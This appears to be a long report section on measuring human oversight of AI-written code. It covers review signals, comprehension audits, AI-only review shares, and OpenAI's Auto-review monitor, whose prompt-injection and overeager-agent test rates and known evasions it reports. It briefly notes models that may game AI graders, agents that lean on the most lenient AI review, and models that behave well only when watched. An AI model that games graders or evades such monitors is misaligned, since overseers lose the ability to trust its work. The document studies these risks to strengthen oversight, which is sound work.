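Approval time is available for almost every pull request but is probably the least reliable of these signals. It includes the wait before anyone opens the change, the active review, the author's revisions, the automated tests and any further waiting. A very short approval time can rule out some kinds of review, but a long one may be mostly waiting.

For the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study, the median time from opening a pull request to a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. The reviewers were also commenting less, so the researchers think the longer times more likely came from growing backlogs or people putting off routine agent work than from greater care.

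Other evidence supports treating delay and effort separately. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), a model that used only information available at submission explained 12% of the variation in time to merge and was off by 24 hours on average. The researchers note that much of the delay can come from queues, test runs and team availability. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) measures effort by the number of reviews and comments rather than by delay, because these counts follow the size of a change more closely.

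Studies also disagree about whether agents' pull requests wait longer to merge than people's. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests merged several times faster and drew less discussion. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports faster merging, but four of the five agents it covers drew more comments than people did. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort* reports slightly more discussion and a longer median time to merge for agents' work. The samples differ, and agents may receive narrower tasks than people do. An outsider who saw only one of these results could easily misjudge how closely people were checking agents' work.

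A company can make the signal more useful by reporting waiting time and active review time separately, if its logs record when the reviewer first opened the change and when each revision arrived. Waiting time is still useful because it shows whether reviewers are short of capacity.

### Tracking how researchers spend their time

Reviews of experiments and training logs may leave no comments or approvals. Chan and colleagues propose software that could cover these reviews by using AI to classify the activity on a researcher's screen. Some categories cover ordinary research work, such as writing code, designing and running experiments, analysing results, reading papers and attending meetings. Others cover directing coding assistants, reviewing AI-generated outputs, and debugging an AI's behaviour or output. The company would report the median and average share of time spent in each category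 and track both over time.

The share of time researchers spend reviewing AI outputs is a direct but rough measure of oversight achieved. It needs to be paired with a count of outputs, because the time spent on each output can fall while the share stays the same. A researcher who spends four hours a week checking 20 outputs has 12 minutes for each. If the number rises to 60 in the same four hours, each gets 4 minutes.

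The software may also misclassify the work. A researcher studying a chart that an agent made could be "analysing results" or "reviewing AI-generated outputs", and the screen may not show which. The software would need provenance records to identify the chart as AI-generated, and clear rules for work that fits both categories.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the software cannot observe mental effort. Ten minutes of hard thought and ten minutes of absent-minded scrolling may look identical, and a researcher who works out on the walk home what is wrong with an experiment leaves no record. Time shares can also shift because the company's priorities change, and they are hard to compare between people who have different skills or work on different problems.

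Software that classifies everything on a screen also raises privacy concerns. It may capture private messages, and employees may reasonably fear that managers will use the results to judge them. Employees who know that the company counts review time could leave diffs open without reading them. Chan and colleagues suggest publishing only company-wide figures. This protects individuals in the published data, but the company still monitors them. Outsiders could see the total time spent on oversight, but not how closely anyone reviewed a particular change. A company could collect less data by recording time only inside its review and experiment tools, but it would miss work done elsewhere.

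### Five signals of human attention

Bodkin and colleagues expect that companies may move away from traditional code review, and propose five kinds of signal that would still show whether people are paying attention:

- **Specification:** how concretely people describe the work they want, and whether they maintain or revise that description. "Make training faster" leaves nearly every decision to the agent, while a request that names the acceptable loss of accuracy does not.
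- **Interaction depth:** how much people probe, question and redirect the agent, for example by asking why it excluded certain runs.
- **Inspection:** how often and for how long people examine what the agent produced.
- **Documentation:** how complete and accurate the documents are, and how much people revise them.
- **Review:** how often people review the agent's code, how quickly, and with how many comments.

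Most of these signals require agent transcripts, the logs of what people asked agents to do and how the agents responded. Transcripts can show attention that isn't visible in a pull request, since an engineer may have spent an hour questioning the agent before opening the pull request. Transcripts are internal records, so outsiders cannot compute most of the signals without the company's help. Bodkin and colleagues collected the review signals from public projects, but nobody has piloted most of the others.

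Instruction length, the number of follow-up questions, the time between messages and the thoroughness of documentation can each mislead as measures of review depth. An expert may write a short instruction because a design document already contains the details. A person may ask many follow-up questions because they are confused. A transcript can show that twenty minutes passed between the agent's answer and the person's next message, but not whether the person spent them reading. An agent can write thorough documentation that no employee has read, so it matters how much people revised it.

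Bodkin and colleagues use the signals to decide where an auditor should look more closely, and set no threshold below which understanding has failed. In their view, neither stable nor worsening signals prove whether understanding is good or poor. They suggest testing the signals against oral examinations in which contributors explain their work. Until someone does, there is little basis for combining the five signals into a single score.

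### Two approved changes of 200 lines

Suppose agents write two changes to the code that scores a company's experiments. Each adds or alters 200 lines, and a person other than the author approves each one. Both changes count the same toward review coverage.

| Signal | Change A | Change B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Active review time | 4 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time per changed line | 1.2 seconds | 9 seconds |
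| Inline comments | 0 | 5 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 0 | 25 |
| Review rounds | 1 | 2 |
| Formal requests for changes | 0 | 1 |
| Submission to approval | 6 minutes | 26 hours |

Change B appears to have had the deeper review, but A's may have been better. Suppose A's reviewer originally wrote the scoring code, and 150 of the 200 lines only rename a variable. Four minutes then leaves almost five seconds for each of the other 50 lines, which may be enough for someone who knows the code well. Suppose also that B waited 24 hours before its reviewer opened it, that the reviewer had never seen the code before, and that all five comments were about names and formatting.

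Some conclusions hold whatever the background. A's reviewer cannot have repeated a two-hour experiment between submission and approval. If the logs also contain no test run from that reviewer, the company has no evidence that the reviewer did more than read. If a person wrote the comments on B, its reviewer opened the change and looked at particular lines. Neither record shows that the reviewer understood how the new code calculates a score.

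The company should have a second person read the 50 substantive lines of A, because an error in scoring code could distort many experiments and the first review left little evidence of depth. It should also look at the first reviewer's other approvals. If that person spends four minutes on every 200-line change, even in unfamiliar code, expertise no longer convincingly explains the speed.

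## How can anyone tell whether the approver understood the work?

Comments, minutes and test runs show what a reviewer did, but not whether they understood the work. To find that out, a company has to ask approvers to explain the work.

### Good records, missing knowledge

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional case, which Claude drafted and they edited. A five-person team builds a program that tries many ways of fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further), scores each run and automatically passes the best version to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code. Every pull request has a review, the automated tests pass, and reviews take as long as usual.

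An auditor asks how the program treats runs that stop early. The team lead says it leaves them out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that crashed could therefore outrank runs that finished, and none of the three knows whether this has happened.

The signals of review depth helped the auditors pick this team, which was merging three times as much work while comments per line fell. But the auditors could not tell from those signals what the team had misunderstood.

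*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how such gaps arise. One cause is approval fatigue, which resembles the habituation that Yu and colleagues suspected. The paper also cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (tests of small parts of a program). Such a developer could leave a detailed record of discussing the plan, running the tests and asking for corrections without ever checking the code.

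*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that how much understanding is enough depends on who needs to understand what, and why. The engineer who maintains the scoring program must know what it does with incomplete runs, while a manager deciding on a release may only need to know how far to trust the scores. The questions put to an approver therefore have to fit the work and the approver's role in it.

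### What OpenAI staff say about reading code

Some researchers say openly that they now read little of the code. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote in his 2026 *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He added that human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven research. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff have to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. He described the change as recent, writing, "i think even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code".

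Both people were in a position to know, and their statements are unflattering to their employer. But two accounts can't establish what is true across a whole company, and neither person gave measurements. Selsam was also writing to warn about AI risk, and his main argument concerns models that behave well only when they think someone is watching. A researcher who doesn't read raw code may still know the design thoroughly and check the results in other ways. The statements are a good reason to examine what researchers understand, but we can't infer from them what an examination would find.

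### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that oversight becomes empty when people understand too little. Their Cognitive Integrity Threshold is the minimum understanding a person needs, in a given field and role, for their oversight to remain meaningful. Someone below it can still approve work but can no longer tell whether they should.

The threshold has three parts:

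- **Verification:** finding contradictions and unsupported steps in output that reads well.
- **Reconstruction:** rebuilding the reasoning behind the work under time pressure, including its assumptions and trade-offs, without an AI summary.
- **Boundary awareness:** recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stopping or calling for help.

Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one part cannot make up for weakness in another. An engineer who notices an odd result but can't work out which assumption failed still can't fix it. To meet the threshold, she has to know what must always be true in the system, how it can fail and why its designers built it that way, but she doesn't have to write the code by hand or remember its syntax.

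The paper suggests four kinds of check for software engineers, all without AI help. An engineer might walk through the code and explain which conditions must hold, diagnose a planted bug, give the reasons for an extension before writing it, or trace the causes of an incident. The checks exclude AI because they are meant to show whether the engineer can still reason when the AI is wrong or unavailable. One sign of failure is that engineers can respond to a bug only by handing it back to the agent.

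Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. They argue that while everything goes well, AI makes up for what people don't know, so nobody notices the decline until something unusual happens. This is a good reason to expect companies to discover the problem suddenly, but it doesn't show that oversight itself has a sharp threshold. An engineer who has forgotten a third of a system could probably still deal with many of its faults. The paper has no data to locate such a threshold, so a company can use the paper to decide what to examine but has to set its own pass mark.

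### An experiment on learning with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less about code when AI helps them write it. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A random half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. The other half had only web search and the instructions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and debugging.

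The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. That is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary (Cohen's d = 0.738). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear only about 1% of the time (p = 0.010). Anthropic, where the research took place, gives the averages as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group, which is a gap of 17 percentage points rather than 15. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.391).

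The gap was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to solve them alone. This is worrying for oversight because a reviewer of AI-written code needs to be able to tell why it fails.

Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Groups that let it write or debug their code averaged between 24% and 39%, while groups that asked it for explanations or only asked conceptual questions averaged between 65% and 86%. But each group had only two to seven people, and they chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious may have chosen to ask questions.

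The experiment also covers only the first hour with an unfamiliar library. An engineer who has worked on a codebase for years starts with far more knowledge and might lose it slowly or not at all. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents need even less human participation. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42. In both cases, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who had the AI produce the answer. A company therefore can't infer how well its engineers understand a piece of work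 from the share of it that AI wrote.

In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, about 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, with stricter warnings, 25% still did. The researchers then switched to a platform that let them record participants' screens. A company that tested its engineers' understanding with an emailed quiz would probably learn little, because the engineers could use AI to answer it.

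### Choosing a contribution and calling the meeting

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, a live examination in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an auditor. They prefer outside auditors, who would need long-term access to the company's code and staff, but a company could also use its own auditors.

The auditors first choose a contribution, such as a new training recipe or a completed experiment. They may pick it at random, because it is important or new, or because signals such as comment rates have worsened. They then study the code, results and decision records without telling the people responsible. If they conclude that the risk is low or the evidence of understanding is good, they can drop the audit and write down why. They can't drop audits of contributions they picked at random, because leaving out the ones that looked safe would make the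 results unrepresentative of the company's work as a whole.

If the auditors go ahead, they notify the team. The team's organisation decides who attends, but the auditors can require anyone who had a material role to attend. The meeting must happen before people have time to learn what they didn't know. If the team misses the deadline, the work is on hold until the meeting happens.

People may cram, so Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, follow-up questions, documents from the time of the work, and a rule that contributors must disclose when an answer rests on something they learned later. These measures would catch a memorised summary, but they may not catch a good engineer who spends an evening with an AI tutor and doesn't mention it. The proposal also doesn't specify how many days' notice is short enough.

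Cramming does little harm to the audited contribution, since somebody now understands it. But it skews the estimate for contributions that nobody audits, because a pass earned by cramming makes the team's usual level of understanding look better than it is.

### Ninety minutes without AI answers

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might be limited to ninety minutes. Contributors can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or compose answers. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They ask follow-up questions when an answer seems thin. The fictional team described its program well and gave good reasons for its scoring method. The team's ignorance became clear only when the auditor asked about early termination and then asked to see the relevant code.

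No single person has to know everything. For each important aspect, at least one of the people responsible must be able to answer, to a depth that depends on the subject:

| Tier | What it covers | What contributors must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, the process followed | A thorough understanding |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate care |
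| Limited | The model's internal workings, root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

The "limited" tier addresses the objection that nobody can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does. The reason for requiring only familiarity with findings and analysis is less clear. In AI R&D, an experiment's conclusion may determine what the company trains next, so approvers should arguably understand it more deeply than any other kind of work.

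A second fictional case shows the effect of this choice. An engineer sees one benchmark score swing by six points, runs the test again, gets a normal result and leaves the first run out of her report. She can't justify this when the auditor asks, but she still passes because she knows what she did and which explanations haven't been ruled out. The auditors treat the omission as an error of scientific judgement and recommend more rigour. A pass therefore means that people can explain their work, but the work may still be wrong.

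### Three grades and their consequences

The auditors give one of three grades:

- **Pass:** the team showed at least the minimum acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined.
- **Conditional pass:** the team has a gap in a less critical area, or lost knowledge when somebody left, and must close the gap by a deadline.
- **Failure:** the team has one critical gap, or a pattern of gaps in an important part of the work.

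After a failure, the company must halt all releases, including internal ones, of every system that depends on the contribution until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. The fictional team would have to find out whether the program had ever promoted an incomplete run, correct the scoring and show that it now understood the code. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the halt stays in force during the appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must roll back affected releases.

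Such severe consequences could turn the audit into a search for someone to blame. Bodkin and colleagues cite Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system she could not understand or control. To prevent this, they would judge the team collectively, forbid disciplinary action or poor performance reviews based on an audit, and make an executive responsible for the remedy. These rules address formal penalties, but if a failed audit delays a major release, colleagues will still know whose answer caused it.

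Lin and colleagues argue that when work leaves people no room for understanding, responsibility should fall on those who decide how the work is done. It would therefore help if each audit report recorded how much time the contributors had, so that readers could distinguish an engineer who had to approve forty changes a day from one who had a week and didn't look.

### How many audits a company needs

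Let p be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − p, so n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find at least one failure with probability d, a company needs this many audits:

**n = ln(1 − d) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If 25% of contributions would fail and the company wants a 99% chance of finding one, n = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.75) = 16.01, which rounds up to 17 audits. If 10% would fail and a 90% chance is enough, n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.9) = 21.85, which rounds up to 22 audits. Bodkin and colleagues give the same numbers.

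If the company carries out those 22 audits and every team passes, it can rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 13%, or roughly one contribution in eight. This is because all 22 would still pass about 5% of the time if the true failure rate were 12.7% (0.873²² ≈ 0.05). The company therefore can't conclude at that confidence level that fewer than 10% of contributions would fail. It would need 59 audits without a failure to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

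These numbers also depend on the auditors recognising every failure. If they recognise only seven in ten, a true failure rate of 10% looks like 7%, and the company needs 32 audits instead of 22 for the same 90% chance. The auditors must also choose contributions at random. If they pick suspicious work instead, they may find failures sooner, but they can't use those results to estimate the rate for the whole company.

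Random audits are good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, which is their main purpose, but they are unlikely to find a single dangerous contribution. If one contribution in 1,000 is both critical and badly understood, 22 random audits have about a 2% chance of including it. A company needs both random and targeted audits and should report their results separately.

### What a trial would cost and show

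Comprehension audits have no record of real-world use, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature. They propose a pilot of 22 audits at a leading AI company, with no binding consequences. Two auditors would work full-time for about three months, roughly 1,000 hours in total. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting the time to train the auditors and set up their access.

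That comes to about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. Audits take little of the researchers' time, so the main constraint is finding auditors who know the field well enough. At the same rate, the 59 audits needed to bring the limit below 5% would take almost 2,700 auditor hours.

In the pilot, the auditors would grade each team separately before comparing notes, aiming to agree on at least 90% of their ratings. High agreement would show that the grading rules are clear, but both auditors could still be fooled. Bodkin and colleagues also admit that finding no gaps could mean either that staff understand their work well or that the audit doesn't work.

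A company could distinguish between these explanations by auditing some people who ought to fail. It could give engineers who never worked on a contribution two days to study it with AI help, then have auditors assess them alongside the real contributors without knowing which teams did the work. If the newcomers passed as often as the real contributors, the audit would not protect against cramming.

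### Could AI review make human understanding unnecessary?

Some would say that human understanding is the wrong thing for comprehension audits to protect. If tests showed that AI reviewers catch more errors than people do, a company might reasonably rely on them and let human understanding decline.

Lin and colleagues reply that more reliable AI gives people less practice at dealing with failures, so they will be least prepared when a rare and serious one occurs. They are probably right about the loss of practice, but that doesn't mean people must remain the safeguard. If another AI system could diagnose and repair rare failures better than well-trained engineers, keeping the engineers in practice might add little safety. Because these failures are rare, there are few cases to show whether an AI system would handle them better.

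Bodkin and colleagues would require human understanding until a developer can present a strong safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe without that understanding. The disagreement is therefore partly about evidence. Good test results might already justify letting AI alone review an internal dashboard, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. The results would have to be much better to justify the same for the code that trains the next model, because flaws there may be hard to detect and undo.

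Even then, somebody has to design the tests of the AI reviewers, judge whether the planted errors resemble real ones and decide what to do when a reviewer misses some. If AI did this work, that AI would need testing too. A company that wants to rely on AI review should therefore begin its comprehension audits with the people who build and test the AI reviewers.

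## How much of the review is done by AI?

A company could say it uses AI-assisted review whether the AI leaves a few comments for a human reviewer who reads every line or approves a change that no person opens. To know how much the review still depends on people, one needs to know how each company divides the work between people and AI.

### Four ways to divide a review

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What a person looks at |
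|---|---|---|
| A person reviews alone | Nothing | The whole change |
| AI comments and a person decides | Points out possible problems | The change and the AI's comments |
| AI filters | Separates suspicious changes from the rest | Only the changes that the AI flagged |
| AI approves | Decides whether the change can go ahead | Nothing |

If a company has a single yes-or-no field for "AI-assisted", it records "yes" for all of the last three arrangements. Suppose two companies each merge 1,000 changes. At one, an AI comments on every change and people read all 1,000. At the other, an AI flags 50 changes and people read only those. Both report 100% AI-assisted review, but people read just 5% of the changes at the second company.

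Filtering is the easiest arrangement to misdescribe, because people take part in it. A person decides what to do about each change the AI flags, but the rest go through on the AI's judgement alone. A company therefore needs to record what happened to each change as well as its general policy. Under the Claude Code team's policy, for example, low-risk changes can merge after AI review alone, but a classifier can still send any of them to a person.

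### Measures of AI's share

The most important number is how much work goes ahead on an AI's word:

**AI-only share = merged changes that only AI reviewed ÷ all merged changes**

Changes that neither a human nor an AI reviewed need a separate count. Otherwise, a company could lower the share of changes that only AI reviewed by switching off the AI reviewer.

**AI comment share = review comments written by AI ÷ all review comments**

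The share of review comments written by AI is easy to compute but ambiguous, because it can rise either when AI comments more or when people comment less. If people and AI each write 100 comments, the share is 50%. It rises to 75% if the AI writes 300 comments and people still write 100, but also if the AI still writes 100 and people write only 33. The company should therefore publish the number of comments from people and from AI.

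**Overrule rate = AI judgements that a person reversed ÷ AI judgements that a person checked**

People can reverse an AI's judgement by dismissing a false warning or by blocking a change that the AI had passed. These need separate rates, because the first shows that the AI flags too much and the second that it misses problems. The Claude Code team already has some data for the first rate, since anyone who closes an AI comment without fixing the problem has to give a reason. A rate near zero is hard to interpret, because the AI may almost always be right or people may have stopped checking.

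**AI miss share = confirmed problems that people found and the AI missed ÷ all confirmed problems found in review**

A company can measure how often AI approves changes with serious problems only if people also review some of those changes. If AI does all the reviewing, the measured share is zero because nobody is looking for problems it missed. The company could have people review a random sample of AI-approved changes without seeing the AI's verdict. If they found serious problems in 6 of 200 changes, the rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. For 10,000 AI-approved changes, that would mean about 140 to 640 with serious problems, plus any that the human reviewers missed.

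**Same-model share = AI-reviewed changes with the same model as author and reviewer ÷ all AI-reviewed changes**

This requires provenance records for the code and similar records for the review, including the model's version. The review records should also include whether the reviewer started afresh or had access to the author's session, because a reviewer that has read the author's reasoning may simply accept it.

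### Anthropic's missed bugs

Anthropic now uses an automated Claude reviewer to check its code before it is merged. Based on a test of the reviewer on old changes, the company estimates that reviewing every change this way would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before they reached users.

This is good evidence that AI review adds something, because every bug in the sample had got past the engineers who wrote the code and whatever checks existed at the time. It doesn't show that AI could replace human reviewers, because the sample leaves out all the bugs that people caught.

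Suppose a codebase had 120 serious bugs and human reviewers caught 90 of them. An AI reviewer that found a third of the 30 they missed would raise the total to 100. If the company then dropped the human reviewers, the total would depend on how many of the 90 bugs people had caught the AI could also find. If it found only a third of those, the total would fall to 40. To match the human reviewers, it would have to find 80 of those 90, or about 89%. Anthropic has not reported what share of human-caught bugs the AI reviewer finds, but it could estimate this by running the reviewer on changes in which people had found bugs.

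The estimate also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer that warns about everything would catch every bug, but engineers would soon ignore it. A relevant warning may also be easier to recognise when one already knows what went wrong. An engineer who saw the same comment among twenty others might have dismissed it.

### OpenAI's replacement for the approval button

OpenAI now lets an AI make a decision that used to be the user's. Its coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands. It needs approval to do anything outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second agent reviews these requests instead of the user. The second agent considers what the user wanted, the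 security policy and the likely effect of the action. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and in more than half of cases Codex then finds an acceptable alternative without asking the user.

In an illustrative example based on OpenAI's internal use, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed a decision. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person therefore had to step in 3 times instead of 720. Across OpenAI's internal use, Codex stopped for human approval roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than without it.

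The published test results are:

| Test | Result |
|---|---:|
| Real requests that Auto-review approved | 99.1% |
| Invented cases of an overeager agent that it refused | 90.3% |
| Invented prompt-injection attacks that it refused | 99.3% |
| Hard monitoring cases in which it refused at least one action | 96.1% |

An overeager agent takes a harmful action, such as weakening a security setting, while pursuing a legitimate task. Auto-review let through almost one in ten such cases. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The 99.3% covers three kinds of attack. Including other kinds, such as destructive deletions, lowers the rate to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. The test behind the 96.1% is lenient because it counts a single refusal as success, even if Auto-review would have allowed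 a harmful action earlier in the same task.

The approval rate is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI measured it on requests that users had approved, so it shows that Auto-review rarely blocks what people would allow. If users approved requests without much thought, Auto-review would score well by approving those requests too. OpenAI also doesn't report how people performed on the dangerous cases, so we can't tell whether a person would have caught more than 90.3% of them.

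It may be more useful to compare Auto-review with what users actually do than with a careful person, who might well do better. Trębacz and colleagues observed that frequent interruptions drove users to switch off the restrictions or to approve commands they didn't fully understand. A sizeable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything and is probably less safe than Auto-review.

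Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers tricked Auto-review into approving commands, and that the tool isn't designed to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where 93% of the actions in the example took place. Detecting this requires separate monitoring of the agent's reasoning and actions. Auto-review also checks individual actions rather than finished code, so a company shouldn't count a change as AI-only just because the agent worked in this mode, since a person may still review the resulting pull request.

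### Managing by exception

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a similar shift for software development as a whole. Bodkin and colleagues quote his 2026 post "Steps of AI Adoption", in which he places Anthropic on the third step and "pushing toward 4". On the third step, development is automated, automatic reviews and controls on what agents receive serve as guardrails, and people get involved only in exceptional cases. On the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands run while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception".

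This seems to go further than the process the Claude Code team described in October 2026, in which a person must still approve every ordinary product change. Both descriptions may be accurate if most changes fall into the low-risk tier, or if Cherny was describing how engineers direct agents rather than how they approve code. Knowing the share of changes reviewed only by AI would resolve the apparent conflict.

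How well managing by exception works also depends on who identifies the exceptions. If an engineer decides in advance that all changes to payment code need human review, people will check those changes even when the AI finds nothing wrong. If the AI decides which changes need review, people see only the problems it has recognised. The safest filter would use fixed rules for the most dangerous code and AI flags for everything else.

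### What engineers report

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if companies think their human reviewers are overwhelmed.

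In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% must have given both answers (47 + 82 − 100), so many organisations seem to use AI review in addition to human review.

The human review may be shallow, however. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. 58% said they grasp the intent of the AI code they review but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

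Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery for 45% of respondents. Half said that developers open at least 25% more pull requests than before they adopted AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests have grown. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to software development with AI, also says that once agents write code quickly, the delays move to planning, review and deployment, which still run at human speed. AI review hasn't obviously removed the delay. Of the respondents, 38% said that review cycles had slowed since they adopted AI, while 25% said that they had sped up.

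Another 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This catches false alarms but not bugs that the AI missed. To find those, people have to look at changes the AI didn't flag, but 68% of those surveyed said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and an engineer who ships risky changes without asking for a review must go through a human reviewer until their record improves. This gives engineers a reason to ask for help, but the company only finds out that an engineer needs supervision after something has gone wrong.

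### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

A second reviewer is most valuable when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an AI-written program contains 100 bugs and an AI reviewer misses 20 of them. If a second reviewer also misses 20% of bugs, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, only about 4 bugs would get past both. A second copy of the first reviewer might miss the same 20.

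If a model misunderstands how a library works, it may write code based on that misunderstanding and then approve the code for the same reason when reviewing it. A fresh session, like the one the Claude Code team gives its first reviewing agent, keeps the reviewer from being swayed by the author's earlier reasoning, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. A model from another company might have that knowledge, although models trained on similar data may still share many errors.

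Models may also learn to please an AI reviewer. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Zvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is an impression rather than a measurement. If he is right, an AI's approval would be weakest as evidence when an agent had optimised its work to get that approval.

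There is also evidence that AI can find many faults in AI work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had repeatedly used AI tools to review their own drafts and had found many of the problems that the human experts later identified. They mostly responded by adding caveats to weak findings instead of changing their approach.

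R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* adds that, in ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance. But the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of several outside AI tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. Two papers are a small sample, and the experts knew that AI had written them. Still, the agents failed less at finding faults than at acting on them. A company that uses AI to review AI work should at least not let the agent that wrote the work choose which review to rely on.

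### Do people stop looking when AI has looked?

An AI reviewer can also make human reviewers less careful. A person who sees that an AI found no problems may reasonably spend less time on the change. When people rely too much on the AI in this way, psychologists call it automation bias.

The best way to see whether the benefit outweighs the harm is to count the bugs that people and AI catch together. Suppose a company plants 100 bugs and the AI flags 50 of them. People working alone would find 60% of the flagged bugs and 60% of the unflagged ones. If they stay equally alert when they see the AI's comments, they catch all 50 flagged bugs and 30 of the others, for a total of 80. If they become less alert and find only 40% of the unflagged bugs, the total is 70, which is still more than the 60 they would find alone. If they find only 10%, the total is 55, and adding the AI has made the review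 worse. The break-even point is 20%, so people could become much less attentive before the AI made the review worse. If the AI flagged only 20 bugs, the break-even point would be 50%, and a small drop in attention would cancel the benefit.

A company could run this as an experiment by randomly assigning reviewers to see no AI comments, to see them from the start, or to see them only after recording their own verdict. The most informative result would be the number of bugs each group found that the AI had missed. If reviewers who saw the comments from the start found far fewer of these bugs, the company could keep most of the benefit by showing the comments later, though reviewers would save less time.

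Accountability may help too. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. Those experiments long predate AI code review, so the size of the effect may be quite different now. The LeadDev survey also asked who is accountable for how code behaves when one AI agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and only 14% named the person who approved it. This is worrying because approvers who think the responsibility lies elsewhere have less reason to check the AI's work.

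### Reviewing research ideas

Someone who reviews a research proposal has to judge whether an experiment is worth doing before anyone knows the result, whereas a code reviewer can often run a test to settle a disagreement. Companies that let AI filter proposals would be relying on AI for this kind of judgement, often called research taste.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick which of two AI safety research proposals researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs in which researchers were strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

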